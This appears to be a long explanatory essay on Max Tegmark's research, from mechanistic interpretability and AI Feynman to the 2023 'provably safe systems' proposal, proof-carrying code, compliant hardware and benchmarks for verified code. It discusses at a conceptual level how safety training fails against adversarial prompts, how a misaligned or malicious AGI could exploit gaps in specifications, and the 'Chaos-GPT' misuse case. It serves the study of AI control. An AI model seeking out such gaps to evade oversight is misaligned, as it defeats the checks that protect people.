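# Max Tegmark: from interpretability research to provably safe AI

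## Tegmark's interpretability research and its purpose, 2018 to 2023

Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked mainly on cosmology until about 2016, when he turned to machine learning. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats such as nuclear war and AI. In AI safety he is known for two ideas that seem at first to conflict. One is that researchers can learn to understand the inner workings of neural networks, and the other is that people should rely on powerful AI only when a mathematical proof shows it meets their requirements.

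### Black boxes and proofs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, pixels or words, multiplies and combines them in many successive layers, and outputs other numbers. A training procedure, not a person, sets the parameters by repeatedly adjusting them towards whatever the engineers have defined as good performance. Tegmark likes to call the parameters knobs. In an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2022) published as *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution...*, he described the language models of the time as huge black boxes with "200 billion knobs" and said that people understood very poorly how they worked. An engineer can print out every parameter of a network and still have little idea why it gave a particular answer.

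Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which representations and algorithms a trained network uses internally. A representation is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to something, such as a song's release year, and an algorithm is the series of steps that turns such patterns into an answer. The field's simplest tool is the linear probe, a linear model that researchers fit to the network's internal activity to test whether they can read some quantity from it.

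Formal verification comes from another tradition and usually starts with a program that people wrote and can read. It needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts lists, the specification might be that the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order. Testing the program on a million lists doesn't prove that it works on any others. A formal proof covers every list because it derives the specification from the program's text, step by step, using fixed rules of logic. A proof checker, itself a small program, checks whether each step follows those rules.

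A proof can be very hard to find, since the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but it is easy to check. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), which makes the case for proof, Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro point to a checker for the MetaMath system that takes 300 lines of Python. A user therefore has to trust the specification and the checker, but not whoever, or whatever, wrote the program. The specification is the weak spot. If it leaves out something that matters, the proof gives no protection there.

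Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are far too messy to verify easily, so something has to come between the neural network and the proof. Tegmark had been looking for it since at least 2018.

### "Intelligible intelligence"

His slogan for the search was "intelligible intelligence". The programme of IJCAI-ECAI 2018, a large AI conference in Stockholm, lists an invited talk by Tegmark on 18 July titled "Intelligible Intelligence & Beneficial Intelligence". According to an attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he said that it is hard to trust AI we do not understand, and that the better we understand it, the better our chances of steering it. He also addressed the old puzzle of why networks keep finding the right function when there are vastly more mathematical functions than networks to approximate them. He argued that the laws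 of the universe make up a tiny and rather simple subset of all possible functions, so a network has far less to approximate.

Five days after the talk, Tegmark began a two-year grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project called *Intelligible Intelligence*. He was to develop an algorithm that turns inscrutable networks into the simplest possible traditional computer code, which either people could understand or formal verification tools could analyse. Verification was thus one of two planned uses for the code from the start. The foundation mentions modest applications, such as tools that compute probation recommendations and "risk scores", where a full understanding might expose hidden biases.

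By early 2021 Tegmark had a more ambitious goal. In *Max Tegmark*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he hoped that people would one day understand every machine-learning system that affects their lives, and even prove that the safety-critical ones always do what they expect. He thought this was possible because he attributed neural networks' power to differentiability, and he dismissed as nonsense some colleagues' suspicion that it comes partly from inscrutability. If you adjust one of a network's parameters slightly, the output changes slightly, and you can see whether it got better or worse. By contrast, changing a random letter in a Python program will probably cause a syntax error, which doesn't help you work out how to improve the program. On this view, networks are excellent for learning, but whatever they learn could then run as ordinary code without them.

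Differentiability explains why a network learns well, but it doesn't imply that everything a network learns has a short symbolic form. To reach that conclusion, Tegmark needed something like his claim about simple laws, and physics was the obvious place to try it out.

### Recovering formulas from data

*AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) addresses symbolic regression, the task of finding an unknown formula from a table of data. Each row of the table lists the values of some variables and, in the last column, the formula's result. Kepler solved such a problem by hand, spending four years and about forty failed attempts on the data for Mars before he arrived at an ellipse. A computer cannot just try all formulas in order of length, because their number grows exponentially with length and the search could take longer than the age of the universe.

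Udrescu and Tegmark exploited the simplifying properties that formulas in physics tend to have. The units on both sides must match. Two variables often matter only through their difference. Often, too, a formula splits into factors that have no variables in common. To test for such a property one needs the value of the function at points that the table does not contain, and this is the network's job. For each formula they generated 100,000 data points, trained a network on most of them, and then evaluated the network wherever they liked. If a function of two variables is the product of a function of $x$ and a function of $y$, for example, then for constants $p$ and $q$

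$$f(x,y)=\frac{f(x,q)\,f(p,y)}{f(p,q)}.$$

The program uses the network to compute both sides. If they agree closely enough, given the network's error, it splits the problem in two and starts again on each part.

Newton's law of gravitation illustrates the whole procedure. The table has nine variables: the gravitational constant, two masses and the six coordinates of two bodies. Matching the units reduces these to six dimensionless ratios. The network then shows that four of the ratios enter only as two differences, $g$ and $h$, which leaves four variables. It also shows that the mass ratio $a$ can be separated out as a factor. The remaining factor is $1/[(1-b)^2+g^2+h^2]$, where $b$ is the ratio of the two bodies' $x$-coordinates. Its reciprocal is a polynomial, which the program finds by solving a system of linear equations.

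The program recovered all 100 equations in a test set from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, while the best earlier software recovered 71. On a harder set, it raised the success rate from 15% to 90%. Within about a year, its successor, *AI Feynman 2.0* (Udrescu, Tan and colleagues, 2020), made the method more robust to noise and bad data, typically by orders of magnitude. The new version also searched for the most accurate formula at each level of complexity.

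These results are strong, but the test was favorable because every table came from a known formula of moderate length. The method needs more help with real observations. Tegmark liked to tell interviewers that the code does in an hour what took Kepler four years. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) reports that researchers have used AI Feynman to recover the orbit of Mars from Kepler's Rudolphine tables, but they had built observational and inductive biases into the method. The same paper finds that symbolic regression is still limited by its reliance on experts to prepare the data and, above all, to choose the coordinate system, which is a large part of the physics.

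Another limit matters more for AI safety. AI Feynman does not examine the network's inner workings. It uses the network to fill in missing data, then produces a formula that works without the network. This method can extract knowledge from a black box when a compact formula for that knowledge exists, but it is unclear whether one exists for translating a sentence or holding a conversation.

### Stage one and stage two

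Tegmark still generalized from the physics. In his conversation with Wiblin and Harris, recorded in May 2022, he described training a black box to do something smart as only the first stage. The second is to extract its knowledge and put it into a safer system that people completely understand, before anyone deploys it. His example was Galileo, who could catch an apple as a boy because the network in his head had learned how apples fly, and who as a man wrote down the equation for the parabola. Engineers who send a rocket to the International Space Station rely on equations like this and can verify beforehand what the guidance computer will do. He added that the rocket flies at least as well as it would if a black box controlled it.

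Tegmark said companies had got as far as they had with AI simply by making black boxes bigger, which he called the worst case and had hoped to avoid. He had wanted slower progress, with more insight into how the systems worked.

Tegmark states the same aim more starkly in *Max Tegmark*, an undated Future of Life Institute profile. He writes that he will trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only if he "can prove it", because however smart it is, it cannot do the impossible. He lists symbolic formulas, invariants and hidden symmetries among his group's recent results but does not mention language models, so he probably wrote the profile before the group's work on them. If so, his demand for proof predates the 2023 paper that made it famous.

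### Space and time in Llama 2

Language models were the hard case for stage two. In October 2023, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark published *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, which examined whether a model trained only to predict the next piece of text also learns something like a map and a calendar. They studied Llama 2, a family of Meta models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which anyone can download. Bastien Liétard and colleagues had looked for geographic knowledge in language models in 2021 and found little, but their largest model had 345 million parameters.

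Gurnee and Tegmark assembled six datasets of names with known positions. Three were spatial: places around the world, places in the mainland United States, and points of interest in New York City. The others held historical figures who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000, songs, films and books with their release dates, and headlines from *The New York Times*. They fed each name to the model and recorded the internal activity, a list of thousands of numbers, at the last piece of the name. Then they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

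$$\hat W=\arg\min_W\;\|Y-AW\|_2^2+\lambda\|W\|_2^2=(A^\top A+\lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

Each row of $A$ holds the activity for one name, $Y$ holds the true dates or coordinates, and the weights $W$ map $A$ to predictions of $Y$. The $\lambda$ term penalizes large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise in the data.

They scored the probe on names it had not seen, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about nine tenths of the variation in the location of world places and roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the variation in the three sets of dates. For places in New York, it accounted for less than half. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

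A probe can score well by memorizing its training data, so Gurnee and Tegmark tried to rule this out. They kept all the works of one artist, and all the locations within one New York complex, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Changing the wording around the names made little difference to the results. In the most telling check, they left out a whole country or American state when fitting the probe. The probe then put the missing country in roughly the right position relative to the others but got its absolute position wrong. So the direction in the model's activity does carry geographic information, but part of the probe's accuracy on the map comes from memorizing where countries lie.

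The larger objection, which applies to all probes, is that a probe shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark conceded that their probes left this open, and looked for single neurons whose incoming or outgoing weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found some, and the activity of these "space neurons" and "time neurons" tracks the true location or date of every kind of thing in the datasets. The neurons arose from training on next-word prediction alone.

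They also changed the activity of individual neurons. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they chose a time neuron whose activity correlates at 0.77 with release dates. They gave the model the beginning of a sentence about when a famous song, film or book was written, and held the neuron at a series of fixed values. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. When they switched off one space neuron, the model's predictions worsened most in sentences about climate types. When they switched off another, many of the worst-affected sentences were ones that should end in "Europe".

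This is real evidence of use, but it is limited because the intervention covers only three titles and one neuron. Switching off the time neurons hurt the model's predictions mostly where the next word began a song or album title, which looks as much like memory of pop records as knowledge of dates. Gurnee and Tegmark only conjectured that such parts belong to a fuller model of the world.

Later work on the same data strengthens the case for time. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) reexamined the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using 29,503 of the songs, films and books and 17,381 of the American places. The earlier probe was trained to predict the year or the coordinates, whereas Modell's method also learns which functions of the year or location a linear probe can best predict. The representations formed curves and surfaces that bend through several dimensions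 and approximately separate the decades and many of the American states. For places, the best of the learned functions was easier to predict than either latitude or longitude.

Modell then took 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and pushed the model's activity along the time curve towards a chosen year. This raised the probability that the model would give a release date within two years of the target, most of all in the layers up to the middle of the network. The effect was partial and varied a good deal with the target year, but 1,400 works are a much better test than three. Modell ran no such experiment on places, so the evidence that the model uses its representation of space still comes mainly from the neurons.

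Even a perfect result here would be only a beginning by the standard of Tegmark's two stages. A probe reads a date from a network, but it does not recover the procedure by which the network uses the date or produce a program that could replace the network.

### The order of the 2023 papers

Tegmark's research on language models must have overlapped with his work on provable safety in 2023. He and Omohundro submitted *Provably Safe Systems* on 5 September, and Gurnee and Tegmark submitted the space-and-time paper four weeks later, on 3 October. Omohundro had already given a talk called "Provably Safe AGI" in May, at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT. These dates do not fit an account in which Tegmark turned to proof after finding language models too hard to understand.

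In the September paper, Tegmark and Omohundro trace their approach to the 2018 talk, among other sources, and still count on interpretability tools to help turn what networks have learned into verified code. In the talk abstract *Neural network interpretability*, Tegmark (2026) still described that conversion as the "ultimate interpretability challenge".

Tegmark does not describe a change of mind in any of these papers, interviews and talks, so any shift has to be inferred from what he emphasized at different times. On that evidence, his method changed less than the stakes and the standard of trust. In 2018 he wanted code that people could understand or that verification tools could analyse, with probation scores as an example. By September 2023 he was discussing artificial general intelligence, and he required proof but treated human understanding of the code as optional.

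## The 2023 argument for provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro call *Provably Safe Systems* a manifesto. They wrote it for a world where companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and where some of these systems will be hostile or controlled by hostile people. They borrow the "security mindset" from computer security, which means assuming that an intelligent opponent is looking for the weakest point and designing the system to withstand that opponent. Most of the argument, including the parts that look extravagant, follows from this assumption.

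### Why training and testing fall short

AI companies make their models safer mainly through further training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a company builds a model of which outputs people prefer and uses it to adjust the network. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is valuable but inadequate against an adversary. They cite a theoretical paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, for the claim that a process that makes bad behavior rarer without removing it leaves the model open to attack by prompting. An attacker will look for a prompt that brings the behavior out, even if an ordinary user may never type it.

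Training also protects people only as long as nobody undoes it, and even careful leading laboratories can't control what strangers do with a copy of a model. When Meta gave academic researchers access to a powerful language model, its parameters leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker soon turned another open-source model into "Chaos-GPT", whose stated goal was to destroy humanity.

Safety evaluations, or "evals", have a different weakness. They can prove that a fault exists but cannot prove that a system has none, so passing them is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

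Omohundro had been making a version of this case for years. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (Omohundro, 2015), he granted that an AI that learned human morality by reinforcement learning might be safe, but he could not see how anyone would become sure enough of its safety to deploy it responsibly. He reasoned that a rigorously correct safety argument is a mathematical proof, and he called proof "the only path that appears to be open to us". His argument was about what people can know, and the 2023 paper adds a bolder claim about what unproved systems must be like.

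### Hardware that refuses

In the proposed path, AI first discovers the algorithms and knowledge, then re-implements them as proof-carrying code, which is software with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification. Finally, the industry adopts a global standard for hardware and operating systems that run only code that comes with a proof of compliance, with specifications that match the risk. George Necula proposed proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis, for modest properties such as type safety (roughly, that a program never mistakes one kind of data for another). Tegmark and Omohundro think it can now be used to prove much more demanding properties, because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to create.

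The proposal depends mostly on the hardware step. A malicious user will not choose to run verified software, so the machine has to require it. Tegmark and Omohundro call such a machine provably compliant hardware. Their examples are a lock that opens only for a correct key, a plane that cannot be flown into buildings, and a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs, that will not run code without a proof. They write that, to the software, the restriction would resemble a law of physics. Someone who stole a model or retrained it for harm would then have no powerful hardware to run it on.

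The paper proposes governing individual actions with "provable contracts", modeled on smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out a transaction when its coded conditions hold. In Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI*, a participant proposes an action and supplies a proof that it meets the contract's requirements, and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof passes a check. The checking software must run on a secure system. A "meta-contract" governs changes to other contracts, for example by setting the voting procedure for an update.

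The paper applies this to a scenario from the non-profit Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group has an AGI design a deadly virus, hires a laboratory to synthesize the DNA, sprays the virus from drones and spreads its message through automated accounts. Tegmark and Omohundro put a check at every stage, from the design software and the GPUs to the drones. In outline, an order to the DNA synthesizer would consist of a sequence and a proof that the sequence meets the machine's safety specification. Secure hardware inside the synthesizer would check the proof, and if any step were invalid, the machine wouldn't start, no matter who placed the order or how clever the designer was. The attacker's remaining option would be to tamper with the machine, so Tegmark and Omohundro also want sensors that detect tampering and circuits that then erase the cryptographic keys.

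The approach depends on the specification, and whether anyone can write one for dangerous DNA became a main point of dispute. Omohundro expected the first contracts to be simpler. In comments under *Provably Safe AI*, a review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that they would most likely be digitally checkable versions of existing rules for people, such as those for biohazard laboratories. A contract can also require a cryptographic signature. A synthesizer that requires a licensing authority's signature is much easier to specify than one that requires a proof of harmlessness, but the signature proves only that the authority approved the order. The term "provable contract" covers both, although they offer very different protection.

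Tegmark and Omohundro do not claim to know how to formalize "don't drive humanity extinct". They want people to write the specifications with help from AI, starting with the easy cases. One of their examples is a specification that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also point out that for 15 years the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorized launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". This anecdote also shows a limit of such proofs, since a proof that nobody could launch without the code would have been correct but nearly worthless.

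Tegmark and Omohundro give first priority to nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and their supply chains. Controlling the chips would also give governments a way to halt AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the physicist Anthony Aguirre with the idea of a GPU that needs a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running. If the tokens expire quickly, whoever issues them can shut down every AI system that depends on them by issuing no more.

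### Why an untrusted AI may write the proof

People have proved whole operating systems correct, notably the seL4 microkernel, but only with what the paper calls gargantuan effort. Provably safe infrastructure would need huge numbers of such proofs quickly, and only AI could supply them. This looks circular, because the scheme is supposed to protect people from AI they can't trust.

The argument relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. In *Provably Safe AI*, a short talk on 9 December, Tegmark (2023) compared this to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognize once you have it. Checking can be simple in Metamath, the proof system that he and Omohundro use as their example, because a proof leaves out no steps and each step applies an axiom or an earlier result by substituting expressions for variables. The checker only has to carry out each substitution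 and compare the symbols. The paper cites a 300-line checker written by Raph Levien. Five independent checkers in five programming languages routinely check Metamath's main library, so a false proof would have to be missed by all of them.

An AI may therefore write the code and the proof, but not the checker. A correct checker rejects any proof that contains an error, whether the error comes from incompetence or deceit, so if the proof passes, the code meets the specification whatever the AI intended. A hostile AI can still decline to help, or write code that meets the specification but does harm in some way the specification doesn't cover.

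Omohundro drew another reason to keep checkers small from Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the UNIX operating system. Thompson described how to doctor a compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, so that it would add a back door to UNIX and the same trick to every new copy of the compiler. The source code of both programs would look clean, and even a proof that it was correct would not rule out the back door. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof*, Omohundro (2013) concluded that proofs must cover every level of a system, starting from a checker short enough for people to write and inspect directly for whatever machine they use.

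In the same post, Omohundro wanted a second safeguard, which got much less attention ten years later. He wrote that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints will look for situations in which the model is wrong. He therefore wanted designers to build AIs that "want" to obey, as well as proving that they must. The 2023 paper stresses that one can validate a proof even if the AI that produced it is misaligned. That is true, but safety also depends on how accurate the model behind the proof is, so Omohundro's earlier worry still applies.

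Finding the proofs remains the expensive part. Tegmark and Omohundro treat it as a search problem, like chess or Go, in which AI had already learned to navigate an exponentially large space. They also point out how much one gains by splitting a proof. Suppose a proof consists of 40 yes-or-no choices, so that there are $2^{40}$ candidates. If someone can name an intermediate result halfway, two searches of $2^{20}$ candidates each will do:

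$$2^{20}+2^{20}=2{,}097{,}152,\qquad 2^{40}=1{,}099{,}511{,}627{,}776.$$

Splitting the search at a halfway point cuts the number of candidates from about 1.1 trillion to about 2.1 million, a factor of more than 500,000. The halfway point must be chosen well, because a false or irrelevant intermediate result doesn't shorten the search. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that language models would make this choice. Good programmers already have an informal argument for why each part of a program works, and a model could turn such arguments into subgoals. In 2022, a system from Meta had proved 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro expected full automation soon, and later progress has supported that forecast.

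### Two routes out of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro want the proof to be about ordinary software rather than a neural network. They expect, "controversially" in their own word, that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify easily. They think ordinary software can replace the networks because, as Tegmark had long argued, a network's strength lies in learning, and ordinary software could run what it has learned on the same chips.

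They also say that nobody should expect a loss of performance, and that verified code may even run more efficiently. The evidence for this is thin. They point out that older methods beat networks at basic tasks such as low-dimensional interpolation (filling in values between known data points), but they acknowledge that trained networks outperform anything people know how to code for translation or conversation. In his December talk, Tegmark offered a partial answer, predicting that the vast majority of a large language model's parameters would turn out to store facts, so that one could move the facts into a database and prove things about a much smaller core of algorithms. If he is right, the task is much smaller, but someone still has to find the core.

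There are two possible ways to get knowledge out of the network. In the first, the AI writes the code itself, and eventually the proof too. People can put what they know into explicit form even though their brains are black boxes to them, as Galileo did when he described the path of a thrown object as a parabola. Tegmark and Omohundro warn that, because humans are the only species that can do this fairly well, an AI may need human-level intelligence before it can put all its knowledge into code. The method would then work only once AGI exists, which some researchers think is too late.

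Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same observation. He said that cats can't code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and he conjectured that this fraction keeps growing with intelligence. If so, a superintelligence would be very good at exporting its knowledge as verified code. But the danger would remain, because extraction would work best on the systems that are most dangerous to run during the process.

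On the second route, another AI extracts the first one's knowledge from its parameters. The advantage of this approach, called mechanistic interpretability or "artificial neuroscience" in the paper, is that the first network need not be able to explain itself. Tegmark and Omohundro give the field three aims: to diagnose trustworthiness, to improve it and to guarantee it. Only the guarantee requires turning what the network has learned into verified code. In 2023 researchers were far from doing that with language models. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could find a date inside Llama 2 but not the procedure that used it, and Tegmark's demonstration in December used a small network that had learned to add binary numbers. He and Omohundro expected the field to speed up once powerful AIs did the work, so the second route may also have to wait for powerful AI.

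Both routes start with a trained network, which conflicts with the plan's own hardware rule. The reviewer on LessWrong noticed that training a network means running it before it has been proven safe, on chips that are supposed to run only proven software. His first reaction was that the strategy made it impossible to train new AIs on high-end GPUs. One way around this would be to prove instead that the training software lets no information about the network out except through the process that proves its safety. The paper does not develop this idea. Its call for specifications in proportion to risk leaves room for such a rule, but for a very capable network the rule would have to contain a possible adversary, which is the problem the scheme was meant to solve.

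### The "only path" argument

The paper's subtitle is *The Only Path to Controllable AGI*, but the text is less consistent. In the abstract, Tegmark and Omohundro call proof the only path that *guarantees* safe, controlled AGI. Later they say it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, and in the closing summary they say it may be the only guaranteed solution. The claim about guarantees is nearly true by definition if only a proof counts as a guarantee. The stronger claims need an argument, which they take from mathematical logic.

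Gödel's completeness theorem, which is distinct from his incompleteness theorems, concerns first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics. A model of a set of axioms is any structure in which they all hold. The theorem states that whatever is true in every model of the axioms can be proved from them. Equivalently, a statement that can't be proved from the axioms is false in at least one model. Tegmark and Omohundro add that even the largest computers have a finite number of states, and infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. They argue that a sufficiently powerful AGI may find that way, and that a malicious one will use it.

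As it stands, the inference has a gap, because a property can hold for every finite machine and still have no proof from the chosen axioms. The theorem guarantees a violation in some model of the axioms, but that model need not be the machine in question, or even be finite. For example, in any machine with finitely many states, if no two states lead to the same next state, then every state has a predecessor. This can't be proved in first-order logic, because it fails for an imaginary machine with states 0, 1, 2 and so on, in which each state leads to the next and nothing leads to 0.

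A complete description of the machine, with all its states and all the transitions between them, can close the gap. Exhaustive checking can then determine, in principle, whether any such safety property holds. The search starts from the initial state, follows every possible input, marks each state it reaches, and stops when no new ones appear. If it reaches a forbidden state, it has found a violation; otherwise, the record of the search is a proof. So for a finite and fully specified system, Tegmark and Omohundro are right that if a property has no proof, the system can violate it.

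But this is a statement about whether a proof exists, and engineers can observe only that they haven't found one. They may miss a proof that exists, because the search, though finite, is too large to finish in practice. A memory of 300 bits, enough for about 38 letters of text, has $2^{300}$ possible states, or about $2\times10^{90}$. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal System Modeling*, gives his students the example of ten 32-bit integers, which have $2^{320}$. He calls this state explosion the number one problem in formal verification, still unsolved though far less crippling than it was forty years before. Verifiers get around it by finding a short argument that covers all the states at once. Such an argument often exists, but Gödel's theorem does not guarantee one, so a system can be safe even if no one will ever write down the proof.

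The reviewer on LessWrong reached a similar view on practical grounds. He thought the "only path" section went a bit too far, since its argument seems to depend on searches so thorough that failing to find a proof means the system is actually unsafe. He also thought people would probably ask for properties that don't quite match their needs, and a system can violate an overly strict property without doing harm.

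Describing the machine accurately is also difficult. A cautious engineer may describe a lock's motor as able to receive any signal at any time. The search then finds a sequence of signals that opens the lock but that the real lock's wiring could never produce. A description that permits too little is worse, because a proof may rule out something that the real device can do. Omohundro had acknowledged in 2013 that one can constrain physical systems only probabilistically, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit in memory.

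Tegmark and Omohundro have a better argument, which doesn't depend on Gödel. They concede that an infrastructure might in theory be safe even if nobody has written a proof. But people deciding whether to rely on it would have to go by beliefs and evidence, which a clever adversary can manipulate. A checked proof is much harder to fake. Omohundro made the same point in 2015, and it is a good reason to want proofs wherever possible and to spend heavily on them; he and Tegmark mention sums of 1 trillion and even 50 trillion dollars. The argument doesn't show that a system without a proof is unsafe, or that no other method could make AGI controllable.

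### Making unbounded AGI illegal

The paper already outlines a policy. Before a company may sell a drug, it has to satisfy government-appointed experts that the drug is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro want the same burden of proof for potentially harmful AI. Enforcement would be automatic, because the law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to ensure that it runs only code with a proof of compliance. They expect this to draw large private investment into safety research, as drug regulation has done for clinical trials.

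In his December talk, Tegmark made the demand shorter and, in one respect, milder. He wanted the law to ban any AGI that lacks proven limits on its danger, or at least quantitative ones, much as American law forbids companies to sell a drug without putting a limit on how many people will suffer side effects. Because a quantitative bound can be a probability, the law could allow some risk of harm, as long as the developer stated how likely the harm was and justified the figure.

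For drugs, the figure comes from trials, and it applies to the public because future patients resemble the trial participants. Adversaries search for failures rather than encountering them at random, so by the paper's own reasoning about evaluations, a low failure rate in tests is little evidence of safety against them. To satisfy both Tegmark's argument and his proposed law, a developer would need to prove that the probability of harm stays below a stated limit even under attack. The paper lists developing methods for such proofs among its open challenges for researchers.

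## From extracting programs to writing verified code, 2023 to 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro had left open two ways to turn a network's knowledge into verified software. Someone could extract it from the network's parameters, or an AI could write the code itself. Tegmark's group tried extraction first. By 2025 it was mostly testing whether language models could write both the code and the proof.

### A program read out of a network

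In February 2024, Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues presented a program synthesis method called MIPS in *Opening the AI black box*. Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from examples or a specification. MIPS trains a network on examples of a task, identifies the algorithm the network has learned, and writes that algorithm as Python code, without human help.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read a list one item at a time. After each item $x_i$ the network updates a set of internal numbers, the hidden state $h_i$, and computes its output $y_i$ from them:

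$$h_i=f(h_{i-1},x_i),\qquad y_i=g(h_i).$$

The hidden state is the network's only memory of earlier items, so anyone who knows what the hidden states represent and how $f$ and $g$ act on them knows the algorithm.

MIPS starts by looking for the smallest network that does the task without errors on the test data. The parameters of such a network still look random because many settings produce the same behavior, so MIPS converts them to a simpler equivalent form. Then it collects the hidden states from all the training examples. In tasks about bits or whole numbers, these states tend to gather at separate points, often on a regular grid. If the points lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, every gap is a multiple of 1.5, so the points stand for the integers 1, 2, 4 and 5, stretched by 1.5 and shifted by 0.2. Once the points are labeled, the network amounts to a lookup table, and MIPS searches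 for the simplest formula that reproduces the table. For the harder integer formulas, it uses the search program from AI Feynman.

Take the addition of two binary numbers. The network reads them one pair of bits at a time, lowest bit first, and its hidden states form four tight clusters, which is enough to store two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labeling the clusters and keeps the labels that give the shortest program. In that program one stored bit, $a$, is the output, and the other, $b$, is the carry, the 1 that schoolchildren write above the next column. If $c$ and $d$ are the incoming bits, then

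$$a_i=b_{i-1}\oplus c_i\oplus d_i,\qquad b_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } b_{i-1}+c_i+d_i>1\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1. With the lowest bit first, 3 is 1, 1, 0 and 1 is 1, 0, 0. The program adds them like this:

| Step | Carry in | Bit of 3 | Bit of 1 | Output | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
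| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output 0, 0, 1 is 4. Engineers know this procedure as the ripple-carry adder, and the network found it from examples alone.

Michaud and colleagues then translated the program by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, and added the annotations the prover needed. Dafny confirmed that the program adds any two ten-bit numbers correctly. There are only about a million such pairs, so a laptop could have tested them all. The exercise demonstrated, on a very small scale, the whole process Tegmark had been describing since 2018, from a trained network to code to a proof.

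Code extracted from a network this way may be correct without giving a reader much insight. The MIPS program for repeating the current number stores 99 minus the number, then outputs 99 minus the stored value. A verifier can handle that easily, but a person reading the code would wonder why it uses 99.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, while GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30. MIPS alone solved 13 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11. The conditions were very unequal, because GPT-4 Turbo saw a list of ten inputs and a list of ten outputs and had three tries, whereas each network trained on at least 10,000 batches of 4,096 examples. Michaud and colleagues had also dropped every task that a network failed to learn perfectly, because they wanted to test extraction rather than learning. They presented the result as a sign that the two methods complement each other, not that MIPS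 was better than language models.

Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for failure. Some networks follow the right rule with a little noise, so a few entries in the lookup table are wrong. A person can still see the rule in the table, but MIPS needs a formula that fits. Other networks never settle into separate states. For example, when the task is to report which number has occurred most often, the network stores information in continuous quantities, so there are no clusters to label. They thought both problems could probably be mitigated. Still, MIPS extracted addition in base 2 but failed in every base from 3 to 7, although carrying works the same way. The largest hidden state any task required had 81 numbers, compared with thousands in each layer of Llama 2.

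In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) worked directly on language models and accepted approximate programs. They studied attention heads, the components that determine how strongly a model draws on each other word when it processes the current one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of where a head attends and asked for a Python program that predicts the pattern from the text alone. For about $150, they obtained one program for each of the 1,664 heads in four models. When they replaced a quarter of the heads with the best-fitting programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by as little as 16% on average.

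The programs replace only the part of a head that determines where it attends. The information the head passes on remains neural, as does the rest of the model. Hayes and colleagues also started with the heads that the programs matched best, and some of those hardly matter. In one model, deleting heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. A language model wrote the programs without using the network's parameters, so even here the practical way to get code was to ask an AI to write it.

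### Asking for the code and the proof

Four months after MIPS, Tegmark and two of his MIPS co-authors were among the researchers who built a test of language models as provers. *DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) starts with the easier half of writing verified code, in which the program exists and only the proof is missing. A Dafny programmer states what a piece of code may assume and what it must guarantee, and Dafny tries to prove the guarantee automatically. It often needs hints, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. For a loop that adds up a list, the hint might be that the running total equals the sum of the items so far.

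Loughridge and colleagues collected 782 verified Dafny programs, most of them from GitHub, deleted the hints and asked five language models to restore them. Each model had up to ten attempts and received Dafny's error messages after a failure, but could not change the specification or turn off the prover. Claude 3 Opus did best, succeeding on 68% of the programs. Since Dafny verifies 27% without any hints, Claude 3 Opus solved a little over half of those that needed them.

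In September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) reported newer models' results on the same programs. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 89%, up from 68% for an earlier model. That is a large gain, although some of it may come from models having seen these public programs in training. Tegmark told an audience that November that success had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, but the 96% counts a program as solved if any of the models solved it, while the 68% is for a single model.

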